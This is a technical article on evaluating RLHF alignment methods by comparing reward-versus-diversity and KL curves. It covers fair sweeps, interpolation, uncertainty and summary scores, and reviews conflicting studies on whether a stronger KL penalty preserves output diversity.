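$$\text{reward}\approx\sum_i w_i r_i,\qquad \mathrm{KL}\approx\sum_i w_i\log(N w_i)$$

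This is an equivalent way to write the estimators of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, who varied β from 0.01 to 10. Recomputing the weights for many values of β traces the whole curve from a single set of samples, without training.

With about 1,000 samples per prompt, most of the curve nearly coincided with the one from 10,000. With 10 or 100 samples, the estimated ceiling was too low and ended at too small a KL. It ends because the KL estimate cannot exceed $\log N$, the value it takes when all the weight falls on one response. This limit is 2.3 nats for 10 samples, 6.9 for 1,000 and 9.2 for 10,000. A team whose policies reach 9 nats therefore needs closer to 10,000 samples per prompt than 1,000.

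Comparing a sweep's best runs with the ceiling shows how much of a method's potential the sweep has reached. On the safety task, the largest possible reward gain within about 9 nats was 2.76. Best-of-n reached 2.72, while the best GRPO and PPO runs reached 2.12 and 2.08. On summarisation, the ceiling was 0.387, and the best GRPO and PPO runs reached 0.282 and 0.214. When methods fall this far short, a small difference between them could easily reverse with better tuning.

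Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that the shortfall is a structural limitation of current reinforcement learning methods, but a large gap may instead be a sign of too little training. In an older experiment, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the same kind of ceiling by reweighting samples from a 124-million-parameter model that wrote cheerful 24-token continuations. PPO was well below the ceiling after 2 million training samples, but longer training closed most of the gap. Such short continuations are a much easier problem than full answers, so this result doesn't settle whether the limitation is structural.

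The curve is an upper bound on reward but not on diversity, because another policy with the same reward as the optimal policy could be more diverse, as the even split among correct answers was in the five-answer example. One can estimate the optimal policy's diversity with the same weights by averaging the distance between pairs of different samples, weighting each pair by $w_iw_j$.

### Rules for a fair sweep

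Each method should get the same tuning effort. Caccia and colleagues ran 300 trials to tune their own GAN and only a sixth as many for the maximum-likelihood model, which makes the maximum-likelihood model's win more convincing. But researchers who introduce a method usually tune it carefully and leave the baseline at its default settings, which favors the new method. The rule for choosing among runs should also be the same for every method. If researchers pick the new method's most diverse run and the baseline's highest-reward run, the comparison is unfair even with equal numbers of trials.

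The curves also have to overlap in reward or KL, because comparing them outside the overlap requires extrapolation. Caccia and colleagues lowered the temperature of the other models until they were about as diverse as the maximum-likelihood model. For one GAN, even a temperature of zero left some randomness because the model also took random noise as input, so they reduced the noise too. If the usual setting doesn't move a method far enough to overlap with the others, researchers should look for another setting that does.

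Each method needs several seeds, and it is better to combine their results at equal reward or KL than at equal steps. If two runs of the same method have reached 6 and 12 nats at step 500, averaging them gives a point at 9 nats whose diversity may not match that of either run at 9 nats. It is better to draw a curve for each seed and show the spread between them. The spread can be large. In the second row of the table from Song and colleagues, the final gap between the methods is 0.048, and the standard deviation across GRPO's three seeds is 0.034.

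Finally, every policy, including the baseline and the untrained reference model, should be sampled at the same set of temperatures. A method that preserves diversity may only have left the policy with flatter token probabilities, and a baseline sampled at temperature 1.2 might be just as varied at the same reward. This control takes less training compute than the others, but it requires many more evaluations. With four values of β and three seeds, each method needs 12 training runs. Five checkpoints per run and four temperatures then give 240 points, and sampling 16 responses to each of 500 prompts at every point means generating and scoring 1.92 million responses.

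## Reading two curves against each other

Suppose researchers use two alignment methods, A and B, to train the same reference model at three strengths each, and measure each resulting model's average reward and per-input diversity on the same prompts. The methods and numbers are invented.

| Run | Reward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| A, weak | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| A, medium | 0.4 | 0.42 |
| A, default | 0.6 | 0.30 |
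| B, weak | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| B, default | 0.3 | 0.44 |
| B, strong | 0.5 | 0.33 |

A paper that ran only the defaults would find B more diverse, 0.44 against 0.30. But A's default run has twice the reward of B's. At a reward of 0.4, A has a run with a diversity of 0.42. B has no run there, so its diversity has to come from interpolation between the runs on either side, with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ and diversities $D_1$ and $D_2$:

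$$D(r)=D_1+\frac{r-r_1}{r_2-r_1}\,(D_2-D_1)$$

Since 0.4 is halfway between 0.3 and 0.5, B's diversity is halfway between 0.44 and 0.33, or 0.385. The ranking has reversed. The same calculation works anywhere in the range of rewards that both methods reached, which runs from 0.2 to 0.5:

| Reward | Diversity of A | Diversity of B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
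| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.385 | 0.035 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

Both interpolated curves are straight between these rewards, so A leads B over the whole shared range. We then say that A dominates B there.

A straight line between two runs is only a guess at the values between them. Both curves bend downwards, so the line is probably slightly too low. This favours A at a reward of 0.4, where A has a real run and B has only an estimate. A parabola through B's three points gives 0.389 instead of 0.385, which still leaves A ahead.

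Engineers who compare video codecs have the same problem, with picture quality and bitrate in place of reward and diversity. In *The Bjøntegaard Bible*, Herglotz, Och and colleagues (2023) checked the field's usual interpolation against extra encodings at intermediate settings. The average error in the final comparison was below 0.5 percentage points for ordinary quality and bitrate curves, but up to 5 points for less standard uses. Using more settings per curve could halve the error. Herglotz, Och and colleagues also require the matching variable to rise steadily along the curve. If a method's reward peaks and then falls, researchers should interpolate separately on each side of the peak.

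### The same runs at equal KL

Now suppose A's three runs used 2, 5 and 10 nats of KL, and B's used 2, 6 and 14. Interpolation gives the following.

| Matched on | Method | Reward | KL (nats) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 0.4 | A | 0.40 | 5 | 0.42 |
| Reward of 0.4 | B | 0.40 | 10 | 0.385 |
| KL of 6 nats | A | 0.44 | 6 | 0.396 |
| KL of 6 nats | B | 0.30 | 6 | 0.44 |

At any reward from 0.2 to 0.5, A is more diverse than B and has a lower KL, so A is the better method in every respect measured here. This is true even though B is more diverse than A at every KL that both methods reached.

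B is more diverse than A at equal KL because it gains less reward per nat. Some of its drift neither raises reward nor lowers diversity, so at 6 nats B is lightly optimised compared with A. A method's lead in diversity at equal KL is therefore convincing only if its reward is at least as high.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL penalty as controlling how far a policy moves, but not in which direction. The paper's method, SignCert-PO, suppresses updates where the reward model seems unreliable. In a plot of a 1-billion-parameter model's training, raising the KL coefficient for Dr. GRPO (a variant of GRPO) kept the policy at lower KL, but SignCert-PO reached the highest gold reward, at a moderate KL. The plot doesn't include diversity, but it shows that two policies at the same KL can have quite different gold rewards.

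### Crossings, gaps and single points

If B's strong run had a diversity of 0.39 instead of 0.33, the curves would cross at a reward of about 0.41. A would be more diverse below that reward and B above it, so the better choice would depend on the target reward. Averaging the gap over the shared range would obscure this, because it would give A a lead of 0.007 when A leads by 0.02 at low reward and B leads by 0.03 at the top. Claiming a crossing also requires more evidence than claiming a lead over the whole range, because a small error in one run can create a crossing or move it a long way.

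When the ranges don't overlap, the curves usually can't show which method is more diverse at equal reward or KL, and extending a curve beyond its last run is unreliable. If A's default run didn't exist, extending the line through its other two runs to a reward of 0.6 would give a diversity of 0.34, but the real run has 0.30. That error is larger than A's lead over B anywhere in the shared range. Diversity often falls faster as training gets harder, so extrapolation tends to overestimate the diversity of whichever method was trained less. Further runs at other strengths can close the gap between the ranges. The untrained reference model can also serve as a zero-strength point for every method that starts from it, which extends the overlap at the low end.

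If one run has both more reward and more diversity than another, it is better outright, and the two curves don't need to overlap to show this. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) uses a 0.5-billion-parameter model to compare a KL penalty with replay, which keeps training on correct solutions that the model found earlier. In the PantryPlan domain, the run with a KL coefficient of 0.3 beat replay on both diversity (0.931 against 0.557) and pass@8 (0.825 against 0.797). In the MathIR domain, neither run won outright, because the same coefficient gave more diversity than replay (0.099 against 0.039) but much lower pass@8 (0.207 against 0.816). The MathIR pair alone doesn't show whether a weaker penalty would have matched replay's accuracy and kept more diversity.

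Caccia and colleagues illustrate the problem with two invented models, each represented by a single point. One model is ahead on quality and the other on diversity. They draw two sets of curves through the same points. In one set, the curves cross; in the other, one model is better everywhere.

If one method has a curve and the other only a point, they can be compared only at that point's reward. Suppose B had only its default run, at a reward of 0.3. At that reward, A's curve has a diversity of 0.46 and B's run has 0.44, so a weaker run of A would have given more diversity for the same reward. A paper introducing B could not use this run to claim an improvement, though B might do better at other settings. If the point lay above A's curve, B would have given more diversity than A's sweep did at that reward. If only the new method has a curve, the result shows at most that it can beat the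 baseline's one run.

A method with an adjustable setting can be tuned to match another method's reward before their diversity is compared. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* for BACo, which writes each response by switching between a base model and its aligned version. They chose the switching threshold at which BACo's average reward matched the 8.08 of min-p sampling, which discards unlikely tokens. At that reward, 15% of BACo's output fell in the range they considered genuinely diverse, compared with 8% for min-p.

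A table of matched figures can still include an unmatched one. *iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) trains image generators and reports each method's diversity at a reward of 0.38 and its reward at a diversity of 1.285. The highest diversity in the table, 1.3067, belongs to the untrained model, whose only point has a reward of 0.3565, so it can't be a figure for diversity at 0.38. For iADD with a KL penalty, the table gives a diversity of 1.3002 at a reward of 0.38, and a reward of exactly 0.38 at a diversity of 1.285. Diversity would have to fall between those two points with no change in reward, so at least one figure is probably not matched as described.

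### Equal averages, unequal prompts

At a reward of 0.4, A's lead over B was 0.035. That lead could exist even if the two methods were equally diverse at equal reward on every single prompt. Suppose half the prompts ask for advice and half for stories, and that both methods follow the same curve on each kind:

| Prompts | Diversity at reward 0.3 | Diversity at reward 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | 0.44 | 0.40 |
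| Stories | 0.44 | 0.33 |

If A earns 0.5 on advice and 0.3 on stories, its average reward is 0.4 and its average diversity is 0.42. If B earns 0.3 on advice and 0.5 on stories, its average reward is also 0.4, but its average diversity is 0.385. These averages match the earlier figures. A's whole lead in diversity would come from raising reward on the prompts where doing so reduces diversity only slightly.

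Training gains vary between prompts. Neupane and colleagues sorted their prompts by the untrained model's reward and found that iADD raised reward by 16.7% on the hardest group, 12.0% on the middle group and 10.5% on the easiest.

Averaging curves before comparing them has reversed a result in video compression. In *The Practice of Averaging Rate-Distortion Curves over Testsets*, Yilmaz, Keleş and Tekalp (2024) compared their own codec with another on seven videos. At equal picture quality, theirs needed less data on six of the videos, and 7.03% less on average across all seven. When they instead averaged each codec's curves over the videos and compared the two average curves, theirs appeared to need 3.56% more. Much of the reversal came from one video with much lower picture quality than the rest. Without that video, the average curves favoured their codec by 1.74%, even though their codec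 had also been better on that video.

To match within prompts, researchers trace both methods' curves for each prompt, compute the gap in diversity at the rewards both methods reached, and average the gaps. Rewards measured on a single prompt are noisy, however. With a pass-or-fail reward and 16 samples, the measured reward has a standard error of 0.125 on a prompt that the model passes half the time, which is larger than most differences between neighbouring checkpoints. Grouping similar prompts is a workable compromise that reduces this error to about 0.018 with 50 prompts per group.

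Researchers should group prompts by the reference model's reward or by prompt type, because these are the same for every method. Sorting prompts by a trained policy's reward would put the same prompt in different groups for different methods. Researchers should also report how many groups had no range of rewards shared by the methods. The methods often differ most on these groups, and leaving them out changes which prompts the average describes.

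### Uncertainty

A gap of 0.035 is hard to interpret without an estimate of how much it would vary. Part of the variation comes from the choice of prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the prompts as a sample from a larger population and computing the difference between two models on each prompt before averaging. The same prompts tend to be hard for both models, so taking the difference cancels out that shared variation. If the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing them by prompt halves the variance of the difference.

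Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for plain averages, but it is the simplest method for an interpolated gap. Researchers draw a new set of prompts from the old one with replacement, recompute reward and diversity for every run, interpolate again and record the gap. They repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the gaps as the interval. Each time they draw a prompt, they must include all its responses from all runs of both methods. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) follows this rule with 20 prompts, keeping all 84 responses to each one together.

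Resampling should also keep related prompts together. Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions could make the standard error three times as large. The effect is often smaller. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, resampling whole groups widened the intervals by 11% to 27% and left the ranking unchanged.

Bootstrapping prompts understates across-input diversity because each sample contains some prompts more than once, which duplicates their responses in the pooled set. Repeatedly drawing a smaller set of prompts without replacement avoids the duplicates, but the resulting interval needs rescaling for the smaller sample size.

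**Error in the matching variable.** If a run's measured reward is wrong, interpolation compares it with the wrong part of the other curve. Let $b$ be the slope of the curve, $s_D$ and $s_r$ the standard errors of diversity and reward, and $s_{Dr}$ the covariance of the two errors. The standard error of diversity at a fixed reward is approximately

$$\sqrt{s_D^2+b^2s_r^2-2b\,s_{Dr}}$$

Suppose that near a reward of 0.4, A and B both have a slope of −0.5 and standard errors of 0.008 in diversity and 0.02 in reward, and that all errors are independent. A's lead of 0.035 is then 3.1 standard errors if we count only the errors in diversity, but 1.9 if we also count the errors in reward. If the errors are correlated instead, the last term of the formula can reduce the standard error, because an error that raises measured reward and lowers measured diversity mostly moves the point along its own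 curve. The bootstrap accounts for all of this automatically, as long as it recomputes reward and diversity together.

Comparing methods at equal reward can't correct a reward score that measures the wrong thing. For a test with human raters, Wang and colleagues tuned BACo and an aligned model to nearly equal scores from a reward model, 5.85 and 5.93. On one of the two sets of prompts, four raters then gave BACo an average quality of 4.04 out of 5 and the aligned model 2.83. The reward model had underrated BACo relative to the aligned model, but it could as easily have overrated BACo, which the raters also found more diverse.

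**Variation between seeds.** Resampling prompts shows how these trained policies would do on new prompts, but not how another training run of the same method would turn out. Suppose diversity at a reward of 0.4 varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02 for each method. With three seeds per method, the 95% interval around A's lead is 0.035 ± 0.045, which includes zero. With ten seeds per method, it is 0.035 ± 0.019.

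Pooling prompts, samples and seeds as if they were all independent hides this. *Commutator Memory* (2026) tested a correction to DPO in six comparisons, with three seeds and ten trials per seed. All six intervals excluded zero when the 30 trials were resampled individually, but only three did when whole seeds were resampled. According to the paper, three seeds are too few for a formal 95% interval by this method. Only ten different sets can be drawn from three seeds with replacement.

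Researchers often draw a frontier through the best runs of a sweep, and some of those runs are there by luck. If five equally good runs have a measurement error of 0.01 in diversity, the best of them will look about 0.012 better than it is. With twenty runs, the best will look about 0.019 better, so the method with the longer sweep gains about 0.007 from noise alone.

*Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms* (2011) shows this by measuring selected frontier settings 100 times each. The results formed clouds of points, and the original frontier consisted of the outliers that had scored best by chance. The remedy is to choose runs on one set of prompts and plot their scores on another, as *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) recommends for model tuning in general. Some chosen runs will then no longer be on the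 frontier, but they should stay on the plot. *Mind the Gap* (2022) shows that dropping them makes the method look better than it would be for a user choosing among its runs.

### Reducing a curve to one number

Comparing ten methods on several measures of diversity produces too many pairs of curves to discuss individually, so many papers reduce each curve to a single score. The safest summary is the average gap between two curves over their shared range, which video engineers call the Bjøntegaard delta when comparing codecs. For A and B it is 0.027 in A's favour. It ignores runs outside the shared range and is undefined when the ranges don't overlap. But it can hide a crossing, and it describes a pair of curves, so it doesn't give each method its own score. Herglotz and colleagues advise also plotting the gap along the whole curve, and drawing conclusions cautiously when the average is smaller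 than the typical interpolation error.

Hypervolume gives each method its own score. With two quantities to maximise, it is the area of the region, down to a chosen reference point, where every point is equalled or beaten on both quantities by at least one of the method's runs. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020) describes it as combining closeness to the true frontier and spread along it in one value. This is also a weakness, because a method with a worse curve can score higher if its sweep is longer. With the reference point at zero reward and zero diversity, A scores 0.244 and B scores 0.206. If A's sweep had stopped at a reward of 0.4, A would score 0.184, less than B, although its curve would still be above B's wherever the two overlap.

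The reference point can change the ranking too. In an example from *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020), one set of solutions scores 11 to another's 19, but 96 to 94 when the reference point is further away. *Dominance Move* (2017) has a similar case, where scores of 44 and 40 become 48 and 49. A common rule, used in *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026), places the point slightly beyond the worst values on the combined frontier. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but adding a new method can move the reference point and change every method's score.

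Wang and colleagues report two scores for BACo. Coverage is the area under a method's curve when quality and diversity are rescaled to a square. Dominance is the method's share of the frontier formed by all methods together. Nudging is an earlier method in which an aligned model inserts tokens into a base model's text. On one pair of models, it had higher coverage than BACo (0.281 against 0.236) but much lower dominance (5.5% against 44.0%). Nudging did reasonably well over a wide range, while BACo more often had the best available trade-off.

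Both scores depend on choices that have little to do with the methods. The square's upper limit for quality is the aligned model's quality at temperature 1, and Wang and colleagues discard points outside the square, so a setting that beats the aligned model on quality is not counted. Dominance also depends on what else is in the comparison. BACo's best version held 31.0% of the frontier when compared only with other versions of BACo, but 14.3% when the other methods were included, while its coverage was 0.474 in both cases.

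A single score also fixes how much reward a given gain in diversity is worth. In one of the comparisons by Neupane and colleagues, iADD had the largest area under the curve, 83.7%, against 73.3% for a version combined with GRPO. The combined version had a clearly higher reward (0.4126 against 0.3830) and slightly lower diversity on the measure used for the area (1.2942 against 1.3035). It was more diverse on another measure, the average visual difference between images for the same prompt. A user who needs a reward of 0.40 would want the combined version, despite its smaller area.

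## Does a stronger KL penalty preserve diversity? Three studies compared

Three studies disagree on whether a stronger KL penalty (a larger β) preserves more of the reference model's diversity. In principle it should, because it keeps the policy closer to that model. Two of the studies found that it did, but Kirk and colleagues found that it made a model's summaries both worse and less varied. The disagreement is hard to resolve because none of the three studies reports the KL divergence reached at every coefficient it tried.

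### The 2024 experiment and its sweep

Earlier evidence that RLHF reduces variety came from a few narrow tasks and relied on word overlap. Kirk and colleagues used several kinds of diversity score to measure the effect of each training stage. They trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, using about 120,000 posts with summaries for SFT and about 64,000 human comparisons for the reward model. They then trained the SFT model using PPO with β = 0.05. They tried five learning rates and kept the one with the highest reward on validation posts.

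GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with reference summaries, and the RLHF model won more often than the SFT model, both on Reddit posts and on news articles unlike the training data. But the RLHF model's 16 summaries of the same post were much more alike, in wording and in meaning, than the SFT model's. The difference in diversity between the two models was much smaller across summaries of different posts. Diversity scores based on contradiction and entailment barely differed between the models.

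They give exact diversity scores for a second set of experiments, which used five sizes of an older model family called OPT. These are the scores for the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters:

| Measure | Per input, SFT | Per input, RLHF | Across inputs, SFT | Across inputs, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams (EAD) | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

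Sixteen identical summaries would have an EAD of about 0.06, so this model wrote nearly the same summary of a post every time. But its summaries of different posts were as varied as the SFT model's. The smallest OPT model, however, lost across-input diversity, with embedding distance falling from 0.73 to 0.63.

PPO started from the SFT model, so comparing the two gives only the first point on PPO's curve and one later point. The only rival method in the experiment is best-of-16, which had a higher win rate than RLHF on summarisation with LLaMA and more across-input diversity in wording and meaning. A plot in the paper's appendix shows its per-input diversity but gives no exact figures.

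Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA with KL penalty coefficients (β) of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0 to test whether β could trade quality for diversity. As β rose, win rates generally fell, and so did diversity, both per input and across inputs. They concluded that adjusting the penalty can't trade one for the other, and that better trade-offs would need more sophisticated methods.

This conclusion rests on four KL coefficients, and the study reports little about the training runs. For the main run at β = 0.05, it plots KL and reward during training and reports that PPO had converged by about 250 steps. It doesn't give the KL reached at the other three coefficients or show that those runs had converged. The error bars on per-input diversity measure variation between posts, so they don't show how much a second training run would differ.

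### Two results in the other direction

Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, replaced PPO with a simpler procedure. The model writes 16 answers to a prompt, a reward model picks the best one, and the model takes a supervised training step on that answer. A KL term in the loss keeps it close to the original model. They compared two training runs that started from LLaMA 7B and differed only in the KL coefficient.

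The model reached the highest reward with a KL coefficient of 0, but its answers became very similar to one another. With a coefficient of 0.35, its reward levelled off slightly lower, and its answers were almost as varied as the untrained model's. The loss of diversity without the penalty was severe. When asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, one model trained this way replied that the conversation violated community standards, and it gave much the same reply to nearly every prompt from a set designed to provoke harmful answers.

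They measured similarity with METEOR, a score for the overlap in wording between two texts. They took pairs of answers from the same set of test prompts, so the score mainly reflects across-input diversity.

Mukobi and colleagues also swept the KL coefficient from 0 to 0.5 with five random seeds, starting once from plain LLaMA and once from an instruction-tuned version. Starting from the instruction-tuned model gave a wider range of coefficients with high reward and low similarity.

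They don't report the KL reached, and their coefficient isn't comparable with β in PPO because it multiplies KL in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy, and the KL term is weighed against a supervised loss instead of a reward. The runs also may not have converged, since in a longer run, training reward kept rising with the logarithm of the number of steps up to step 8,192, four times the default length.

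It is also unclear from the two runs whether the penalty improved the trade-off between reward and diversity or only limited optimisation. If the unpenalised run had stopped when it reached the penalised run's final reward, its answers might have been just as varied. Mukobi and colleagues plot reward and diversity throughout training, so they could have made this comparison without new runs, but they didn't.

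The other study, *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025), tested a bonus for exploring. Its method, CD-RLHF, trains a small network to predict a language model's next internal state from its current state and the token it generates. A large prediction error suggests that the model has reached an unfamiliar state. CD-RLHF gives the policy a bonus based on this error whenever it generates a token other than the most likely one. The bonus shrinks as the network learns and its errors get smaller.

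They trained the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2B on Reddit summaries with β at 0.05 and 0.075, both with and without the bonus. With or without it, the larger β gave more diverse summaries and lower reward. They show this in a bar chart, without exact figures. Raising the sampling temperature during training from 0.8 to 1.0 also increased diversity, but by less.

The 2024 experiment found that changing the KL coefficient could not trade off diversity against quality, yet Sun and colleagues cite it as evidence that the KL term strongly influences the balance between the two.

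| | PPO on LLaMA 7B (2024) | SuperHF (2023) | CD-RLHF (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | 0.01, 0.05, 0.5, 1.0 | 0 and 0.35, then 0 to 0.5 | 0.05 and 0.075 |
| Diversity | Per-input and across-input | Mainly across-input | Per-input |
| Effect of a larger coefficient | Lower win rate, less diversity | Slightly lower reward, more diversity | Lower reward, more diversity |
| KL reached | Plotted for 0.05 only | Not reported | Not reported |
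| Convergence | Reported for 0.05 only | Reward still rising in a longer run | PPO needed the whole run to reach a reward that CD-RLHF reached about halfway |
| Basis for comparing methods | Usual settings | Tuned or usual settings | Equal β |

The results conflict less than they seem to. Sun and colleagues tried two coefficients within the range from 0.05 to 0.5, and Kirk and colleagues tested only the two ends of that range. Diversity could rise as the coefficient increases just above 0.05, then fall at higher values. The coefficients also may not be comparable across studies, because the studies used different reward models and the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward.

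### Equal coefficients, unequal KL

Sun and colleagues compared PPO with and without the bonus at the same β. That doesn't match the two methods on KL, because the bonus changes what the policy is optimising. If $b(y)$ is the total bonus for a response and $\eta$ is its weight, the best policy for the combined objective is

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{(r(y)+\eta\,b(y))/\beta}$$

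The penalty now has to hold back the reward and the bonus together. When β is large enough that the policy stays close to the reference model, its KL is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\frac{1}{2\beta^2}\left[\mathrm{Var}(r)+2\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,b)+\eta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(b)\right]$$

with the variances and covariance taken over the reference model's responses. A bonus that is unrelated to reward therefore increases KL at a fixed β. A bonus that mostly goes to low-reward responses can reduce it, because it cancels part of the pull towards high reward.

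Both cases can occur in the earlier five-answer example. There, the reference model gives A half the time and each other answer one time in eight, and A, B and C are correct. Suppose the bonus is worth 0.5 and every policy reaches its optimum.

| Bonus of 0.5 for | β | Reward | KL (nats) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.957 | 0.157 | 1.04 |
| Every answer except A | 0.5 | 0.928 | 0.222 | 1.31 |
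| D and E only | 0.5 | 0.891 | 0.063 | 1.19 |
| Nothing | 0.688 | 0.928 | 0.108 | 1.11 |
| Nothing | 0.334 | 0.984 | 0.222 | 0.95 |
| Nothing | 1 | 0.891 | 0.063 | 1.19 |

A bonus for every answer except A resembles the curiosity bonus, which also adds nothing for the most likely choice. At β = 0.5, the non-A bonus raises KL by about 40%. Compared with the plain objective, it increases diversity, measured by entropy, by 0.27 nats at equal β, 0.20 at equal reward and 0.36 at equal KL.

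The bonus for D and E rewards only wrong answers. At β = 0.5, it appears to add 0.15 nats of entropy, but the resulting policy is identical to the one the plain objective produces at β = 1. If the two methods were compared at the same β, the bonus would get credit for diversity that a stronger KL penalty could have provided.

The actual bonus in CD-RLHF changes during training and depends on what the policy has already tried, so we can't calculate its KL from these formulas, but the reported rewards do help. The diversity column below is based on distinct n-grams in ten summaries of the same post. Both methods use the same β in each row.

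| Model | β | PPO, reward | CD-RLHF, reward | PPO, diversity | CD-RLHF, diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.213 | 0.284 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.05 | 2.02 | 2.02 | 0.118 | 0.136 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.05 | 1.14 | 1.17 | 0.172 | 0.242 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.1 | 3.33 | 3.49 | 0.228 | 0.292 |

CD-RLHF's reward is at least as high as PPO's in every row, so weaker optimisation of the reward can't explain its extra diversity. On Gemma-7B, the two methods happen to have equal rewards to two decimal places, and CD-RLHF's diversity is 15% higher.

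The scores come from the reward model used in training, which CD-RLHF could have exploited more than PPO did. There is little sign of this in a separate comparison by Sun and colleagues, which used the highest-scoring of ten summaries from each Llama-3.2-3B model. GPT-4 preferred CD-RLHF's summary on 27 of 50 posts and PPO's on 23.

They also varied how often the policy receives the bonus. Giving it only for tokens outside the ten most likely reduced diversity on Gemma-2B from 0.284 to 0.261, which is still well above plain PPO. The reward stayed at 0.95. Giving it for every token lowered the reward to 0.88 without a clear gain in diversity.

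This is reasonable evidence that the bonus improves the trade-off between reward and diversity on Reddit summaries, though the results table doesn't report variation between seeds. The results also don't show how far either policy drifted from the reference model. On a set of general instructions, CD-RLHF had lower reward than PPO for two of the four models, by 0.01 and 0.03. Judging the trade-off for those two models would require a curve of reward against diversity for plain PPO.

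### Why the sweeps may disagree

The 2024 result is surprising because, under the training objective, the best policy approaches the SFT model as β grows and recovers its diversity. The identity that Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved implies that the best policy's KL is less than its reward gain divided by β. If the gain at β = 1 were two points, roughly the span of the reward plot for the main run, the KL would be below 2 nats. Keeping only the best seventh of the SFT model's summaries also gives a KL of about 2 nats. A policy that close to the SFT model should still write many different summaries of a post.

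The low diversity at β = 1 therefore more likely comes from how training went than from the objective. A policy that has barely moved from the SFT model is about as diverse as that model, so stopping too early can't explain the low diversity. The policy must have moved, despite the stronger penalty, in a direction that reduced both quality and diversity.

The studies don't test why this happened, so the explanations that follow are conjecture.

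**Unsuitable settings.** Kirk and colleagues don't say whether they chose a new learning rate for each β in the sweep. If they kept the rate that worked best at β = 0.05, the other runs may have been badly tuned. Mukobi and colleagues saw how much this can matter when they varied only the KL coefficient in their PPO baseline and kept the other settings from their best PPO run. The reward was about −2.8 for coefficients from 0 to 0.1, −1.85 at 0.2, and −2.13 at 0.4. They blame the low rewards at small coefficients on unstable training. In a wider set of hyperparameter sweeps, 37% of their PPO runs diverged.

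The unstable PPO runs had weak KL penalties, whereas the puzzling LLaMA runs had strong ones. The PPO results therefore show only that, in general, changing β alone can make a run train badly. Bad training still seems the most likely explanation for the LLaMA results, since a badly trained policy can easily lose both quality and diversity.

With a large β, noise from the KL penalty could make up more of each PPO update. The penalty is part of the reward, and its value for a single response is noisy. PPO uses the reward to estimate how much better or worse than expected each token was. Kirk and colleagues rescaled these estimates to a standard spread, a common practice that keeps the updates from shrinking.

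A policy that has already drifted from the reference model can reduce its total KL penalty by writing shorter summaries. Very short summaries might score worse and have less room to differ from one another. Reporting the average length at each β would be enough to check whether this happened.

SuperHF's similarity score mostly compares answers to different prompts, while the largest diversity losses in the 2024 experiment were among answers to the same prompt. This difference in measures can't explain the whole disagreement, because diversity across inputs also fell in the 2024 sweep.

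A stable training algorithm may respond more predictably to its KL coefficient. SuperHF applies its penalty through a supervised loss, without PPO's noisy estimates. In the same hyperparameter sweeps, reward increased over training in 85.4% of SuperHF runs and 15.0% of PPO runs. SuperHF's stability can't explain the result that Sun and colleagues obtained with PPO, although they changed β by only half and may have stayed within a range where PPO trained well.

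*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation for conflicting findings about the KL penalty, based on models that learn to find paths through a network. Diversity keeps declining during training if there is no penalty. Adding one prevents the probability of a useful next step from becoming arbitrarily small, so the model keeps some of its original variety but has lower training accuracy. This variety can help a capable starting model on new problems, but the penalty hinders learning when the starting model is weak.

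This could explain why a strong penalty lowers quality in some studies, and it fits SuperHF's finding that a wider range of penalty coefficients works well after instruction tuning. But it doesn't explain why a strong penalty would reduce diversity, because the penalty preserves diversity in this analysis.

Knowing the KL reached at β = 1 would narrow down the explanations. A large KL would mean that the penalty had failed to keep the policy close to the SFT model. A small KL would probably mean that the policy had moved towards the SFT model's most likely summaries, which can reduce entropy by much more than the KL, as shown earlier.

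### Later sweeps

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) does report the KL its runs reached. The study compared PPO with KLQ, a method that trains the policy by predicting the future reward of each token. The researchers swept the KL coefficient for both methods, using 1-billion-parameter Pythia models on Reddit summaries and dialogue. They plotted the reward on held-out prompts against the KL at the end of training.

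The two methods' curves were very similar, and neither rose steadily. Some runs had a higher KL but a lower reward than their neighbours, which Brown and colleagues attribute to noise in training. They didn't measure diversity, so we can't tell from their data whether a higher β preserved it. But diversity could be just as noisy as reward, in which case a sweep with only one run at each of four coefficients could show a misleading trend.

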